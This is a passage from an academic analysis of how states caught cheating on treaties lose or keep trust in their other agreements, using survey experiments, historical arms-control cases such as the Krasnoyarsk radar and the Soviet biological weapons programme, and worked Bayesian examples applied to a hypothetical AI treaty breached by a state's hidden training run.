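The surveys do not show that South Koreans overestimated the size of the loss of trust, however. On artifacts, they expected the breach to reduce trust by 12.6 points, but it fell by 23.3 among Americans. If trust in tariff and artifact promises would have been equal without the breach, the loss on tariffs was about 13 points among Americans, and South Koreans expected a loss of between 11 and 14. Kim warns against comparing sizes across the two surveys, since translation alone could change the answers. Without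 that comparison, the surveys show only that South Koreans expected distrust to vary less across subjects than it did.

Arvia's public also could not object to the hidden training run beforehand, because it would learn of the run only when everyone else did. Only the officials who knew of the project could be deterred, and it is unclear whether those officials would make the same mistake.

Kim draws on Tang (2005), who argues that leaders constantly worry about their country's reputation for resolve, yet do not judge other states by their past behaviour. If Tang is right, experience in government does not stop leaders from worrying about a reputation that other leaders ignore. But Cebul and colleagues cite research in which policymakers were more patient than the public and better at seeing a problem from an opponent's side. A leader with those habits would ask what Corvane and other partners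 stood to lose.

Good advisers could also look up the record, which shows mostly small or fading penalties and little firm evidence of losses in other fields. A government that wanted to cheat would have every reason to read that record optimistically. Still, no state has ever broken an AI treaty, so the advisers could not be sure what the penalties would be, and that uncertainty alone might deter a cautious leader. But deterrence that depends on leaders overestimating the penalties is fragile, because once one state cheated and kept most of its other agreements, other leaders would see that they had overestimated them.

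Observers also try to guess what other observers think, and this can make a real loss larger. *Compliance and Contestation* (Morse and Pratt 2019) gives the example of a permanent member of the UN Security Council that would rather not be alone in vetoing a punishment. Similarly, Corvane's officials might believe Arvia's food certificates and still insist on outside inspectors because they expect shoppers or foreign buyers to doubt the certificates.

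### Denials and excuses

Respondents who read Kim's story learned about the breach from independent monitors and heard no reply from South Korea, whereas real governments argue back. According to Morse and Pratt, an accused state first tries to avoid responsibility, then tries to persuade others that the violation was minor or will not happen again.

The UN Human Rights Committee found that Sweden and Kyrgyzstan had each sent asylum seekers to states that tortured them. Sweden largely accepted the finding but mostly blamed Egypt, which it said had misled Swedish officials. Kyrgyzstan said that its duties to the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a regional security body, had compelled it to send the men to Uzbekistan. Kyrgyzstan thus presented its breach of one agreement as loyalty to another, and its partners in that organization might well have trusted it more afterwards. Arvia could likewise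 tell its allies that it broke the AI treaty to protect them.

In *Smoke and Mirrors* (Morse and Pratt, 2025), the same scholars tested which defences work. About 2,800 Americans read that news outlets had accused an unnamed country of invading its neighbour or of imprisoning its political opponents. The accused government then did one of four things:

- It declined to comment.
- It denied the facts, for example by blaming separatists for the invasion.
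- It attacked the law, for example by calling traditional limits on force obsolete.
- It admitted the act but pleaded special circumstances, such as a need to defend itself against countries harbouring terrorists.

Respondents then said whether they would support condemnation, economic penalties, expulsion from a UN body and help for the victims. Denial reduced support for these measures by a fifth of a standard deviation, a modest effect. Pleading special circumstances reduced it by nearly twice as much, an effect about 50% larger than that of the country's record of compliance with international law. Attacking the law had no clear effect. A statement from a UN expert body contradicting the government cancelled the effect of denial but only weakened the effect of pleading special circumstances.

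Morse and Pratt repeated the experiment in late 2024 with 285 officials, most of them from foreign and defence ministries. The results were similar, which is some evidence that surveys of the public are at least some guide to governments. The sample was limited, since only 2% of the roughly 22,000 LinkedIn users the researchers messaged took part, and more than half of the final group were American. Excuses worked well on officials from richer countries such as the United States and Britain, while denials worked better on officials from countries such as India and Nigeria. The sample was too small to establish that this difference is real, but if it is, Arvia could offer different defences to different partners.

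Support for sanctions is support for a linkage penalty, and only indirect evidence about trust. Denials made the American respondents less certain that the violation had happened, which is more relevant here because such doubt should limit the spread of distrust. In the earlier Bayesian example with a shared trait, a proven breach lowered Corvane's expectation of compliance on customs from 86% to 63%. Suppose Arvia's denials leave Corvane only 60% sure of the breach, and that Corvane would expect 90% compliance if it knew Arvia was innocent. Its expectation is then 0.6 × 63% + 0.4 × 90%, or about 74%, a fall of 12 points instead of 23.

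An excuse affects trust less predictably. Corvane might accept that Arvia faced an emergency and feel less angry, yet conclude that Arvia will break other promises in the next emergency. Or it might decide that almost any state would have done the same. It would then learn little about Arvia in particular, as in Guzman's threshold model.

These results suggest that, under an AI treaty, inspectors who found the chips and the trained model could refute Arvia's denial. Arvia would then probably claim that Belmar had been cheating too, or that national survival was at stake. Inspectors might be able to check whether Belmar had cheated, but no physical evidence would settle whether Arvia's survival was at stake.

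### Apologising or attacking the treaty at home

A government also has to answer to its own citizens, and what pleases them may alarm its partners. In *Strategies of Contestation* (Morse and Pratt, 2022), 2,529 Americans read that a future US government had violated a treaty on torture, trade or chemical weapons. When the government did not respond, more than 60% thought it likely to violate international law again. When it apologised or recommitted to the treaty, 45% did. Blaming and firing a junior official reduced the share by less.

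When the government attacked the treaty, respondents thought it more likely to break the law in future but also more devoted to its own citizens. On balance, they were more willing to vote for it than if it had stayed silent. The effects were nearly the same whether the treaty covered torture, tariffs or chemical weapons. A government that lost some trust abroad by attacking a treaty could therefore gain votes at home, which weakens Kim's suggestion that citizens will demand compliance because they fear for the country's reputation.

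Supporters may simply follow their leader. Arias and Bassan-Nygate also surveyed Americans in January 2025, just before Trump's second inauguration, and report in Good Authority that signs of a US withdrawal weakened support for the Paris agreement, especially among Trump's supporters. Cheating might provoke more anger than withdrawal, but Arvia's leaders could hope for similar loyalty if they presented the hidden project as a patriotic necessity.

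### What voters want done about a violator

Even when citizens are sure that another state has misbehaved, they have to weigh the harm that punishing it would do to their own country against the risk that leniency could encourage more misbehaviour. Walter (2026), in *Public opinion on foreign policy responses to non-cooperation*, studied this choice in seven real disputes over sanctions on Russia, Turkey's attempt to block Finland and Sweden from joining NATO, and British and Swiss requests for exceptions to the European Union's market rules. Some respondents read how a tough response would hurt their own country, for example by raising energy prices. Others read that giving way might invite more misbehaviour, and the rest read both arguments or neither.

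Most people in most of the disputes opposed giving way from the start. Reading about the costs of toughness made them more willing to compromise, but not when they also read about the danger of encouraging others. Reading about that danger alone changed little, and Walter infers that respondents already had it in mind. This is good news for anyone hoping that states would punish cheating on an AI treaty, though it again concerns deliberate penalties more than lost trust. Refusing to deal with a state that might soon sell the most capable AI systems could cost far more than the sanctions and trade disputes in these surveys.

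The pattern held only among people who thought the other state was in the wrong and who wanted to avoid the consequences described. Views on who was in the wrong varied greatly between countries even after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which everyone could see. More than 90% of Finns and Swedes held Russia mainly or entirely responsible for the situation, compared with 40% of Hungarians, whose government had openly opposed tougher sanctions. Public opinion could divide at least as sharply over a training run that only inspectors had seen.

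## What happened to the other agreements of states caught cheating on arms control?

Most of the violators' other agreements survived, and several violators soon signed new ones, often with the governments that had caught them. When other agreements did suffer, it was usually because a victim wanted leverage or felt threatened. Clear cases of distrust spreading from arms control to an unrelated subject are hard to find.

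Most of these states hid their violations, at least at first, so their cases resemble Arvia's secret training run more closely than treaty exits or loan defaults do. They also concern security, the field with the fewest examples in Schmidt's data.

### Does a violation make a state look dangerous?

Guzman concluded that international law has little force when the stakes are as high as in arms control. Blandford (2011), in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, replies that Guzman counts only the future treaties a violator loses. A state that breaks a security agreement may also frighten others into forming alliances against it, building up forces, or withholding informal help such as military bases, overflight rights and votes at the United Nations. These losses come from fear of what the violator will do, so they are threat responses, although Blandford calls them reputational.

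Fear of the violation is difficult to separate from fear of the weapons, as with Dorsa's reaction to Arvia's AI project. Blandford accepts that the weapons matter but thinks the breach adds to the fear, because it draws attention to them and suggests that the state will not respect the limits it accepted. He also thinks a breach can help governments agree on which rival is dangerous, which they often dispute. It serves as what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point, a signal that lets people coordinate without an authority to direct them.

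Blandford's best evidence is a memorandum that Clark Clifford, President Truman's special counsel, sent to Truman in September 1946. Clifford and his assistant George Elsey listed 15 wartime and postwar agreements that they believed the Soviet Union had broken in whole or in part. They proposed to forecast Soviet policy from this record, which is how a reputation for compliance is supposed to work. They advised Truman to consider no disarmament proposals while Soviet aggression remained possible, and to support the democracies that the Soviet Union threatened. Blandford traces the policies that led to the NATO alliance in 1949 partly to this reasoning.

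The memorandum shows that senior officials can treat broken promises as a sign of danger. It is weaker evidence that the broken promises themselves caused the alarm, since Soviet troops were also in Eastern Europe and had stayed in northern Iran past the agreed date. Elsey later said that Truman had relied too much on the narrow question of whether the Russians kept agreements. Blandford also cites the historian Melvyn Leffler, who found that both governments had kept some wartime agreements and disregarded others.

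### Germany's new agreements

The Treaty of Versailles, which the victors of the First World War imposed on Germany in 1919, limited the size of the German army and banned Germany from having an air force. By 1933 the British government had a secret memorandum with evidence that Germany was building military aircraft. In March 1935 Hitler stopped hiding the rearmament and announced that Germany had an air force and would bring back conscription.

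Three months after Germany publicly broke the arms limits in the Treaty of Versailles, Britain signed a naval agreement that let Germany build a fleet up to 35% the size of Britain's, far more than the treaty allowed. Britain preferred a limit Germany had accepted to one it would probably ignore. The episode resembles the oil cartel that Downs and Jones discuss, whose members bargain again with the cheater because they all still want limits.

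France, by contrast, signed a mutual assistance pact with the Soviet Union in May 1935, the kind of hostile alliance that Blandford's theory predicts. But French diplomats had been working towards such a pact since 1934, so the March announcement at most sped it up.

Germany then sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936 and took over Austria in 1938, again in breach of Versailles. Britain and France still signed the Munich Agreement with Hitler in September 1938, giving him the German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. Their policy changed only after he occupied the Czech lands in March 1939, when Britain promised to defend Poland.

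Blandford attributes the difference to the treaties. By the 1930s many people in Western Europe thought Versailles was unfair and out of date, so they learned little about Germany's intentions when it broke the treaty. The Munich Agreement was recent and clear, and Hitler had negotiated it himself. This fits Guzman's point that observers learn less from a breach they already expected.

However, the two breaches also differed in what Germany did. In 1938 the British foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, had distinguished between Germany's "racial efforts", meaning its support for Germans abroad, and a desire for conquest, which he did not see in Hitler. Occupying the Czechs, who were not Germans, made that distinction impossible to maintain and would have alarmed Britain even without an agreement to break.

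Guzman argues that Hitler had no reason to value a good reputation in 1939, since he could not expect to sign treaties with other states while conquering them. Blandford counters that an opposing alliance is a serious disadvantage for a state about to go to war with one of its members. Both arguments apply to a state seeking a decisive strategic advantage in AI, which may not care about losing future treaties but would still have to worry about an alliance strong enough to stop it.

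### A radar in Siberia

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defences against missiles. It required new early-warning radars to stand near a country's borders and face outwards, because an inland radar might help guide interceptors. Large radars take years to build, so the rule was also meant to give each side plenty of warning if the other began preparing a defence.

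In July 1983 the United States detected a large radar under construction far inland, near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. A Soviet representative called the American complaint groundless, according to The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. Soviet officials said the radar would track objects in space. But in a private note from December 1986, published by George Washington University, the Soviet arms control official Vitaly Katayev admitted that the radar's location contradicted the ABM Treaty.

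The violation did not stop the two countries from making other agreements. In December 1987, while the radar was still standing, they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of missiles. That same month President Reagan said there could be no confidence in agreements if a country could choose which provisions to obey.

The United States did make two other negotiations depend on the radar, one on the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which was to cut long-range nuclear weapons, and one on missile defence and space. The U.S. government's *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) said that it would be "impossible to conclude" agreements in either area until the Soviet Union dismantled the radar.

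Secret records of a White House meeting in July 1988 show how American officials saw this refusal. The State Department's John Whitehead said the aim was to get the radar taken down. The arms control adviser Max Kampelman described the refusal to conclude START as a response to the violation, though perhaps not a sufficient one, according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*. These statements suggest a linkage penalty, although START and the broken treaty both dealt with nuclear arms.

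Lost trust may also have played a part. Deep cuts in long-range missiles are riskier if the other side might be preparing a nationwide defence, because a smaller force is easier to stop. That risk could explain why the radar delayed START but not the INF Treaty, which covered shorter-range missiles. Downs and Jones's test is inconclusive here, because delaying START gave the United States both protection and leverage.

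The officials were much less willing to end the ABM Treaty itself. They argued over whether to declare the radar a "material breach", the legal term for a violation serious enough to let the victim suspend a treaty. The defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, wanted to declare it one. Kampelman warned that other countries would see this as a first step towards withdrawal, and Whitehead said the Soviet Union was better prepared than the United States to take advantage if the treaty collapsed. According to the options paper attached to the *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*, no agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty. The Soviet Union had been caught cheating but did not lose the treaty, because the United States still wanted it.

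The Soviet side tried to gain something from complying. According to Powell's paper, it hinted that it would take down the radar as part of a new strategic arms treaty. The State Department Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* reports that in October 1988 Soviet experts offered to turn the site into an international space centre and to install American computer parts. The Americans insisted that the buildings be removed, including the foundations.

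In September 1989 the Soviet Union announced that it would dismantle the whole radar station. The next month the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar was an "open violation", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. The United States and the Soviet Union signed START in July 1991.

There is little evidence that the radar delayed START for years or that the American condition forced the Soviet Union to give way. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Remove Major Obstacle to Arms Treaty* reported in September 1989 that negotiators had finished 80–90% of START while Reagan was president. The main obstacle it identified was a Soviet demand, just dropped, for limits on American missile defences. It did not mention the radar. The talks had also resumed in June 1989, three months before the Soviet Union promised to dismantle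 the radar. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, wanted better relations with the West in any case.

The case also gives little support to Blandford's prediction that rivals will arm. The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* notes that the radar strengthened the argument for the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a missile shield. But Reagan had announced the plan in March 1983, before the United States detected the radar. Powell's paper says that in 1988 the government did not wish to make any specific military response to the radar.

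The Soviet Union may not have been seeking a great advantage. At the White House meeting, CIA Director William Webster said it had probably put the radar inland to fill a gap in its warning system, because the land nearer the border was too desolate to build on. Other states have less reason to be alarmed by a breach committed for convenience than by an attempt to gain dominance.

### The secret biological weapons programme

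The Soviet Union was also violating the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans development and possession but has no provision for on-site inspections. Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* describes a network of 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. The production plants could have begun making germ weapons by the thousands of tons within a year of receiving orders.

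Western governments had suspected such a programme since an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979. They learned much more in late October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain. Days earlier, Shevardnadze had admitted the radar violation and told parliament that Soviet policy was to acknowledge mistakes rather than conceal them.

The United States and Britain kept Pasechnik's information quiet. President Bush did not raise it when he met Gorbachev at Malta that December. The Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* attributes his silence to political reasons. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, points to the pressing questions of Germany's future and Gorbachev's weakening position at home. The American and British ambassadors protested privately in Moscow on May 14, 1990.

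Less than three weeks later, on June 1, Bush and Gorbachev signed several agreements in Washington, including one to destroy most of their chemical weapons. If distrust spreads most easily between similar treaties, this agreement should have been among the first affected, yet Bush signed it while the Soviet Union was still lying about biological weapons. The two presidents discussed the biological programme in private the next day. The agreement never took effect, but there is no clear evidence that the programme was the reason.

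The United States was willing to attach conditions to trade at the time. In May the secretary of state, James Baker, warned that Soviet pressure on the Baltic republics would hold up a trade agreement, according to the National Security Archive (2020). A White House fact sheet (1990) also tied the agreement to a new Soviet emigration law. The conditions in the fact sheet did not include the biological weapons programme.

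Leitenberg counts as many as 15 occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which American and British leaders or officials pressed the Soviet government to close the programme. None succeeded, and at the end of July Bush signed START. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme and promised to end it. The United States and Britain said in September 1992 that it was still going on. The US Senate still approved START on October 1, and Bush and Yeltsin signed a second treaty, START II, in January 1993, according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Preface* to its START documents. American and European programmes also helped pay to convert some of the laboratories to civilian work.

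The biological weapons programme was a far more serious violation than the radar, but it harmed the Soviet Union less in other negotiations. Blandford cites the lawyer Kenneth Abbott's judgment that the radar turned out not to be a significant violation. One reason for the difference is that the United States had publicly accused the Soviet Union over the radar, and both houses of Congress had voted to support the charge. The United States could also name a remedy for the radar that satellites could confirm. By 1990, Western leaders also wanted Gorbachev's cooperation on Germany and feared for his survival. The harm to a violator depended heavily on what the victims wanted from it at the time.

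Anyone counting on spillover as a punishment faces a serious difficulty, because the governments that discover a violation may prefer to keep quiet. If Belmar detected Arvia's training run through its own intelligence but needed Arvia's help in a war or a financial crisis, it might protest privately and never tell Corvane.

Once a state has lied about a violation, fear of losing trust gives it a reason to keep lying, and this may have prolonged the Soviet deception. In January 1990 the foreign ministry suggested sharing some information with the United States. Hoffman reports that the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected because this would contradict every Soviet claim never to have had biological weapons. The foreign ministry backed down the next day.

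In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty, and in 2019 it left that treaty. Yet in 2021 the two countries extended New START, the successor to START, for five years.

### North Korea's shrinking deals

North Korea lost more trust. Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, it froze the reactor programme that could supply plutonium for bombs, in return for fuel oil and two reactors less suited to making weapons. In October 2002, American officials accused it of secretly enriching uranium, another route to a bomb. They said North Korean diplomats had admitted this in a meeting, but North Korea later denied it. The evidence was disputed until 2010, when North Korea showed a visiting American scientist an enrichment plant.

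The United States and its partners stopped the oil deliveries before the end of 2002 without waiting for such proof, and North Korea expelled international inspectors and restarted its reactor. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Losing the oil and the promised reactors was part of the collapse penalty. Blandford adds that other states saw the withdrawal from the NPT as threatening even though it may have been lawful.

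North Korea still obtained new agreements. In September 2005 it promised the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea that it would abandon its nuclear weapons. The text called for "action for action", so that neither side would have to act far ahead of the other. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. In a more modest deal in February 2012, it agreed to pause nuclear tests, long-range missile launches and enrichment at its main site, while the United States prepared to send 240,000 tonnes of food.

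These deals suggest that a record of cheating leads to stricter and smaller agreements more than to complete exclusion, much as Mattes found with alliances. But while the United States was negotiating, North Korea was getting closer to a working bomb and then had one. That might have changed the terms even if North Korea had kept every promise.

The 2012 deal also provides the closest example in these cases of a true spillover cost. Within weeks North Korea announced that it would launch a satellite on a long-range rocket, and the United States suspended the food aid. American officials said they could no longer trust North Korea's assurances about who would receive the food. The broken promise about rockets had made them doubt a promise on a very different subject. However, both promises came from the same talks, and suspending the aid also punished North Korea for the launch.

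Guzman describes North Korea and Iran as pariah states with little reputation left to lose. This could help explain why North Korea kept breaking agreements after the first one collapsed, since each new violation did little to change what its partners already believed about it.

### Sanctions on Iran

Iran belongs to the NPT and must declare its nuclear materials to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed an enrichment plant that Iran had not declared. The UN Security Council began imposing sanctions in December 2006, and the United States and the European Union later added severe restrictions on Iran's banks and oil exports.

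These sanctions were mainly a linkage penalty. Governments targeted oil and banking because Iran depended on both, not because they expected it to break its oil contracts, and they offered relief if it changed its nuclear policy. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on enrichment and extensive inspections, and the other parties agreed to lift many of the sanctions. Like the Soviet Union and North Korea, Iran had obtained a new agreement from the governments that accused it of cheating, but the strict inspections suggest that they did not trust its word.

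Other states also responded to Iran as a threat. Blandford cites leaked American diplomatic cables showing that fear of Iran's nuclear programme had united Israel with Saudi Arabia and other Arab rivals. These countries would have feared an Iranian bomb whether or not Iran had joined the NPT.

The violation mattered more for bringing in states that felt less threatened. Blandford observes that the United States built its case on technical points, some as obscure as the timing of Iran's reports to the IAEA. The resulting findings gave governments a legal basis for acting together, and Russia and China both voted for the 2006 sanctions. This is good evidence for his claim that a broken rule helps states coordinate, although here they coordinated a linkage penalty instead of an alliance. It also suggests that a credible inspectorate could make an AI treaty easier to enforce, by giving Belmar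 better evidence than its own intelligence to show other governments.

### How well does the theory fit?

| Violation | When others knew | What happened to other agreements | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany breaks the Versailles limits | British evidence by 1933; public from March 1935 | Naval agreement with Britain in 1935; Munich Agreement in 1938 | Limited threat response |
| Germany breaks the Munich Agreement | At once, in March 1939 | Germany ended the naval agreement in April | Strong threat response; lost trust |
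| Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk | July 1983 | INF Treaty signed in 1987; United States refused to conclude START while the radar stood | Linkage penalty; some lost trust |
| Soviet biological weapons | Suspected from 1979; detailed evidence in late 1989 | Several agreements signed in 1990 and START in 1991 | Almost none visible |
| North Korean enrichment and later breaches | American accusation in October 2002 | New deals in 2005 and 2012; food aid suspended in 2012 | Collapse penalty; lost trust |
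| Iran's undeclared nuclear work | 2002 | Sanctions on trade and banking; new nuclear deal in 2015 | Linkage penalty; threat response |

The cases partly support Blandford. Hostile alliances did form against Germany in 1939 and the Soviet Union in 1949, but both countries had also taken control of their neighbours, not only broken promises. The radar led to little new arming, and the biological weapons programme had no clear effect on alliances. States can also respond to a threat when nobody has broken a treaty, as American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China show. A violation seems to strengthen the response most when it is public and gives governments a reason to act together that they would otherwise lack.

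Blandford's evidence for the loss of informal cooperation comes from the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which many lawyers considered illegal. Turkey and Saudi Arabia denied the United States the use of bases or transport routes. Blandford suggests that no alliance formed against the United States because it was far away, many countries relied on it for protection, and no rival power was strong enough to lead one. Those explanations are reasonable, but he also explains the weak response to Germany before 1939 by saying that the law was out of date. A theory that can explain both strong and weak reactions after the fact is hard to test, which was Brewster's complaint about Guzman.

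In most cases the broken treaty survived. The ABM Treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002, and the Biological Weapons Convention and the NPT are still in force. The other members thought a treaty with one cheater was better than no treaty. An AI treaty might survive for the same reason, but its members would find it much harder to tolerate a violation that could soon put them at the cheater's mercy.

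### Violations that never happened

Six violations by four countries cannot show how much cheating damages a state's reputation on average. They are famous cases, chosen partly because good records exist, and a different selection might show more or less damage. They do disprove sweeping claims, such as the claim that governments always refuse new agreements with a state they have caught cheating. They also show that some mechanisms are possible, such as a victim hiding a violation to protect other negotiations.

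A more basic problem is that states deterred by reputation leave no violation to study. Suppose ten governments consider building a forbidden weapon. Seven expect to lose valuable agreements on trade and defence and decide against it, while three expect to lose little and go ahead. A historian who studies the three violators will find small penalties and may conclude that reputation hardly matters, although it deterred the other seven. Studies of treaty exits have the same bias, but it is probably worse here because there are so few cases.

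This does not justify assuming that the seven governments exist. To find them, researchers would need records of leaders who considered a violation and rejected it, and would have to check whether those leaders mentioned other agreements or only the risk of retaliation. Such records are rare because governments seldom write down every violation they consider and often keep weapons plans secret for decades. Until researchers find more of them, the history of arms control provides much more evidence about how states treat a known cheater than about how many potential cheaters were deterred by fear of that treatment.

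## What does cheating for a decisive advantage tell others about a state's ordinary promises?

Cheating for a decisive advantage reveals less about a state's ordinary promises than a smaller breach would. A government that breaks a fisheries agreement to catch slightly more cod has shown that it will go back on its word for little gain. But many otherwise honest governments might hide a training run if they expected it to give them a lead nobody could oppose, so partners of a government that does this have less reason to doubt its tariff commitments or food certificates.

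### A breach that most states might commit

In Guzman's threshold model, a breach that observers expected even from a good state brings "no reputational sanction". Reputation can change a state's decision only when the decision is close, and he expects stronger forces to outweigh the effect of law more often in national security than in trade.

In the earlier Bayesian example the temptation was modest, and Arvia's breach lowered Corvane's expectation of compliance on customs from 86% to 63%. Now suppose the prize is so large that reliable states cheat with probability 0.4 instead of 0.05, and opportunists with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5. Corvane again starts with a 0.8 probability that Arvia is reliable, and the breach could have come about in two ways:

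- Arvia is reliable and cheated anyway, with probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.
- Arvia is an opportunist and cheated, with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

The total is 0.50, so Corvane's belief that Arvia is reliable falls from 0.8 to 0.32/0.50, or 0.64. The temptation to falsify food certificates has not changed, so Corvane still expects a reliable state to keep the customs agreement 95% of the time and an opportunist to keep it half the time. It therefore expects Arvia to keep the agreement about 79% of the time (0.64 × 95% + 0.36 × 50%).

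Trust falls by 7 points instead of 23, even though Corvane is certain that the same trait governs both fields. If it puts only a 0.3 probability on a shared trait, as before, trust falls by about 2 points, and few governments would pay for inspectors because of so small a drop. The fall is smaller because an opportunist is only a little more than twice as likely as a reliable state to commit this breach, compared with ten times as likely for the ordinary one. If both kinds of state were certain to cheat, Corvane would learn nothing from the breach about which kind it was dealing with.

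The comparison somewhat understates Arvia's incentive to comply. A government deciding whether to cheat compares its reputation after cheating with its reputation after keeping the treaty, and resisting a great temptation can improve the latter. In Guzman's theory, a state's reputation improves when it complies although others expected a breach. If Arvia keeps the AI treaty, Corvane's expectation that Arvia will comply on customs rises to 93%. The gap between complying and cheating is then 14 points, compared with 27 in the ordinary case, so the larger gain from cheating roughly halves the reputational incentive to comply.

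Arvia may struggle to get that reward, though, because other states don't see a government turn down a secret project. Corvane might attribute Arvia's good behaviour to a shortage of chips or the quality of the inspectors.

### How large did the prize look from outside?

Guzman's simple model assumes that observers know what the state stood to gain, though he says a fuller theory could relax this. That is a strong assumption for AI, because an official in Corvane who thinks talk of decisive advantage is exaggerated will conclude that the state broke a major treaty for an ordinary gain.

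Suppose Corvane initially thinks the prize was equally likely to be huge or modest. The breach is evidence that it was huge, because states in the example cheat 50% of the time for a huge prize and 14% of the time for a modest one. After the breach, Corvane puts the probability that the prize was huge at 78%, and it expects about 75% compliance on customs. The more Arvia can persuade others that the prize was irresistible, the less they should doubt its ordinary promises, but the more they will worry about what it plans to do with the prize.

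The argument also has limits for a treaty that states actually signed. If everyone had expected Arvia to cheat regardless, Belmar would have had little reason to hold back its own programme. If Belmar signed because it thought Arvia trustworthy, the breach tells others something new about Arvia, but if Belmar was relying on the inspectors, the breach mostly shows that Arvia thought it could fool them.

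Arvia might answer that a technical discovery after the signing had made the treaty obsolete. Guzman accepts that breaking an obsolete treaty does little harm to a state's reputation, and he counts a treaty as obsolete when circumstances or technology have changed so much that nobody expects compliance. But Arvia hid its training run. If it had believed that others no longer expected it to comply, it would have had no need to hide anything, and it could have used the exit clause.

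### Do high stakes reveal character?

Goldfien and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that observers learn more about a leader from a choice when more is at stake. They study reputations for resolve, so their results apply to treaty compliance only by analogy. In one of their examples, President Reagan fired 11,345 striking air traffic controllers in August 1981. The strike had nothing to do with foreign policy, but a congressional aide reported that Soviet officials were impressed.

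In their model, a rival watches a leader make one choice and then decides whether to challenge that leader in an international crisis. How much the rival learns depends partly on cost similarity, the probability that standing firm costs the leader the same in both situations. It also depends on salience, how much the earlier choice matters to the leader compared with the crisis. Greater salience makes the choice more informative because it discourages posturing. A weak leader might fight over something minor to look tough, but a leader who could lose power tomorrow will focus on that threat instead.

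They tested the theory by asking people how likely an invented leader was to stand firm in a crisis, while varying what the leader had done before. Violently suppressing protests at home raised expectations that the leader would stand firm as much as having fought in an earlier crisis did. Staging a coup and bargaining hard over health care reform also raised those expectations. A supplementary experiment supported the general pattern, although no single domestic choice in it was as informative as a past crisis.

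Goldfien and colleagues disagree with Guzman less than it seems, because the two theories concern different kinds of high stakes. In Goldfien and colleagues' model, an important choice has large downsides as well as large benefits, so resolute and timid leaders still choose differently. Guzman has in mind a gain that outweighs the downsides by so much that nearly everyone makes the same choice.

Cheating on an AI treaty could reveal a lot or a little about a state, depending on what it expected to happen. If Arvia risked war and the loss of a treaty it wanted, many governments in its place would have held back, so others can learn a good deal about its appetite for risk. If it expected to win safely, or was convinced that Belmar was about to win, almost any government might have done the same, so others would learn less about Arvia.

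Even a revealing choice affects a leader's reputation only in situations where the information is relevant. Goldfien and colleagues find that, in their model, a choice has no effect on a leader's reputation below a minimum level of cost similarity, however much was at stake. A willingness to gamble for dominance matters for arms races and military crises, but it has little to do with whether a ministry carries out meat inspections.

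A cutoff like this makes sense when an observer has only two options. Suppose Corvane will sign without outside inspectors as long as it expects at least 70% compliance from Arvia. If its estimate falls from 86% to 79%, Corvane trusts Arvia less but will still sign without inspectors. If the estimate falls to 63%, it will not.

### Which agreements would suffer

According to Downs and Jones, a violation damages trust in a state's other agreements when those agreements face similar pressures and the state values them no more than the one it broke. The temptation to cheat on an AI treaty is peculiar to AI, so the first condition should limit the damage. But if Arvia relied on the treaty to protect it from a race it feared, it broke perhaps its most valuable agreement, and nearly all its others meet the second condition.

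An example with invented numbers shows how the conditions combine. Suppose the AI treaty is worth 100 to Arvia, an agreement not to attack other countries' computer networks is worth 20, and the customs agreement is worth 10. A discovery then makes a forbidden training run worth 300 more to Arvia, so it breaks the AI treaty. The new system would also make network attacks worth 40 more, so Arvia breaks the cyber agreement as well. The discovery doesn't make false food certificates more profitable, so Arvia keeps the customs agreement, even though it values that agreement least.

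A low value makes an agreement fragile only if the pressure reaches it. Applied to the agreements a large state is likely to have, the same reasoning gives roughly this ranking, which nobody has yet tested:

| Agreement | Does the AI prize add to the temptation to cheat? | Likely loss of trust |
|---|---|---|
| New AI limits, shared monitoring of chips | Directly | Largest |
| Cyber and arms control | Strongly, since advanced AI could help with attacks, weapons design and concealment | Large |
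| Chip supply, shared computing, joint research | Strongly, since these supply what a racing state needs | Large |
| Defence pacts | Partly, since a state with a large lead may need allies less | Moderate |
| Long-term loans | Slightly, unless the race strains the budget | Small |
| Tariffs, fisheries, food safety | Hardly at all | Smallest |

Goldfien and colleagues cite Crescenzi's argument that a state learns more from another country's treatment of a third party when the state resembles that third party. A military rival of Arvia's would see itself in Belmar's position more easily than Corvane would.

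Other countries would share much of Arvia's loss in the AI row. If the breach shows that the prize tempts even reliable states, partners should also lower their trust in the AI promises of every other country able to race, including Belmar. They would want tighter inspections for everybody. Arvia and its rivals would all find a new AI agreement harder to get, so the loss would be a poor punishment for Arvia.

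### If the cheating succeeds

Other states may depend too heavily on a state that has won a decisive advantage to stop cooperating with it. In *World Out of Balance*, Brooks and Wohlforth examine the claim that the United States must follow the rules of international institutions or lose cooperation in the institutions it cares about. They conclude that this constraint is "inoperative" for American security policy. They also find that growing American dependence on foreign suppliers, markets and capital has given other countries little leverage over that policy, because those countries and their firms depend so heavily on the American economy.

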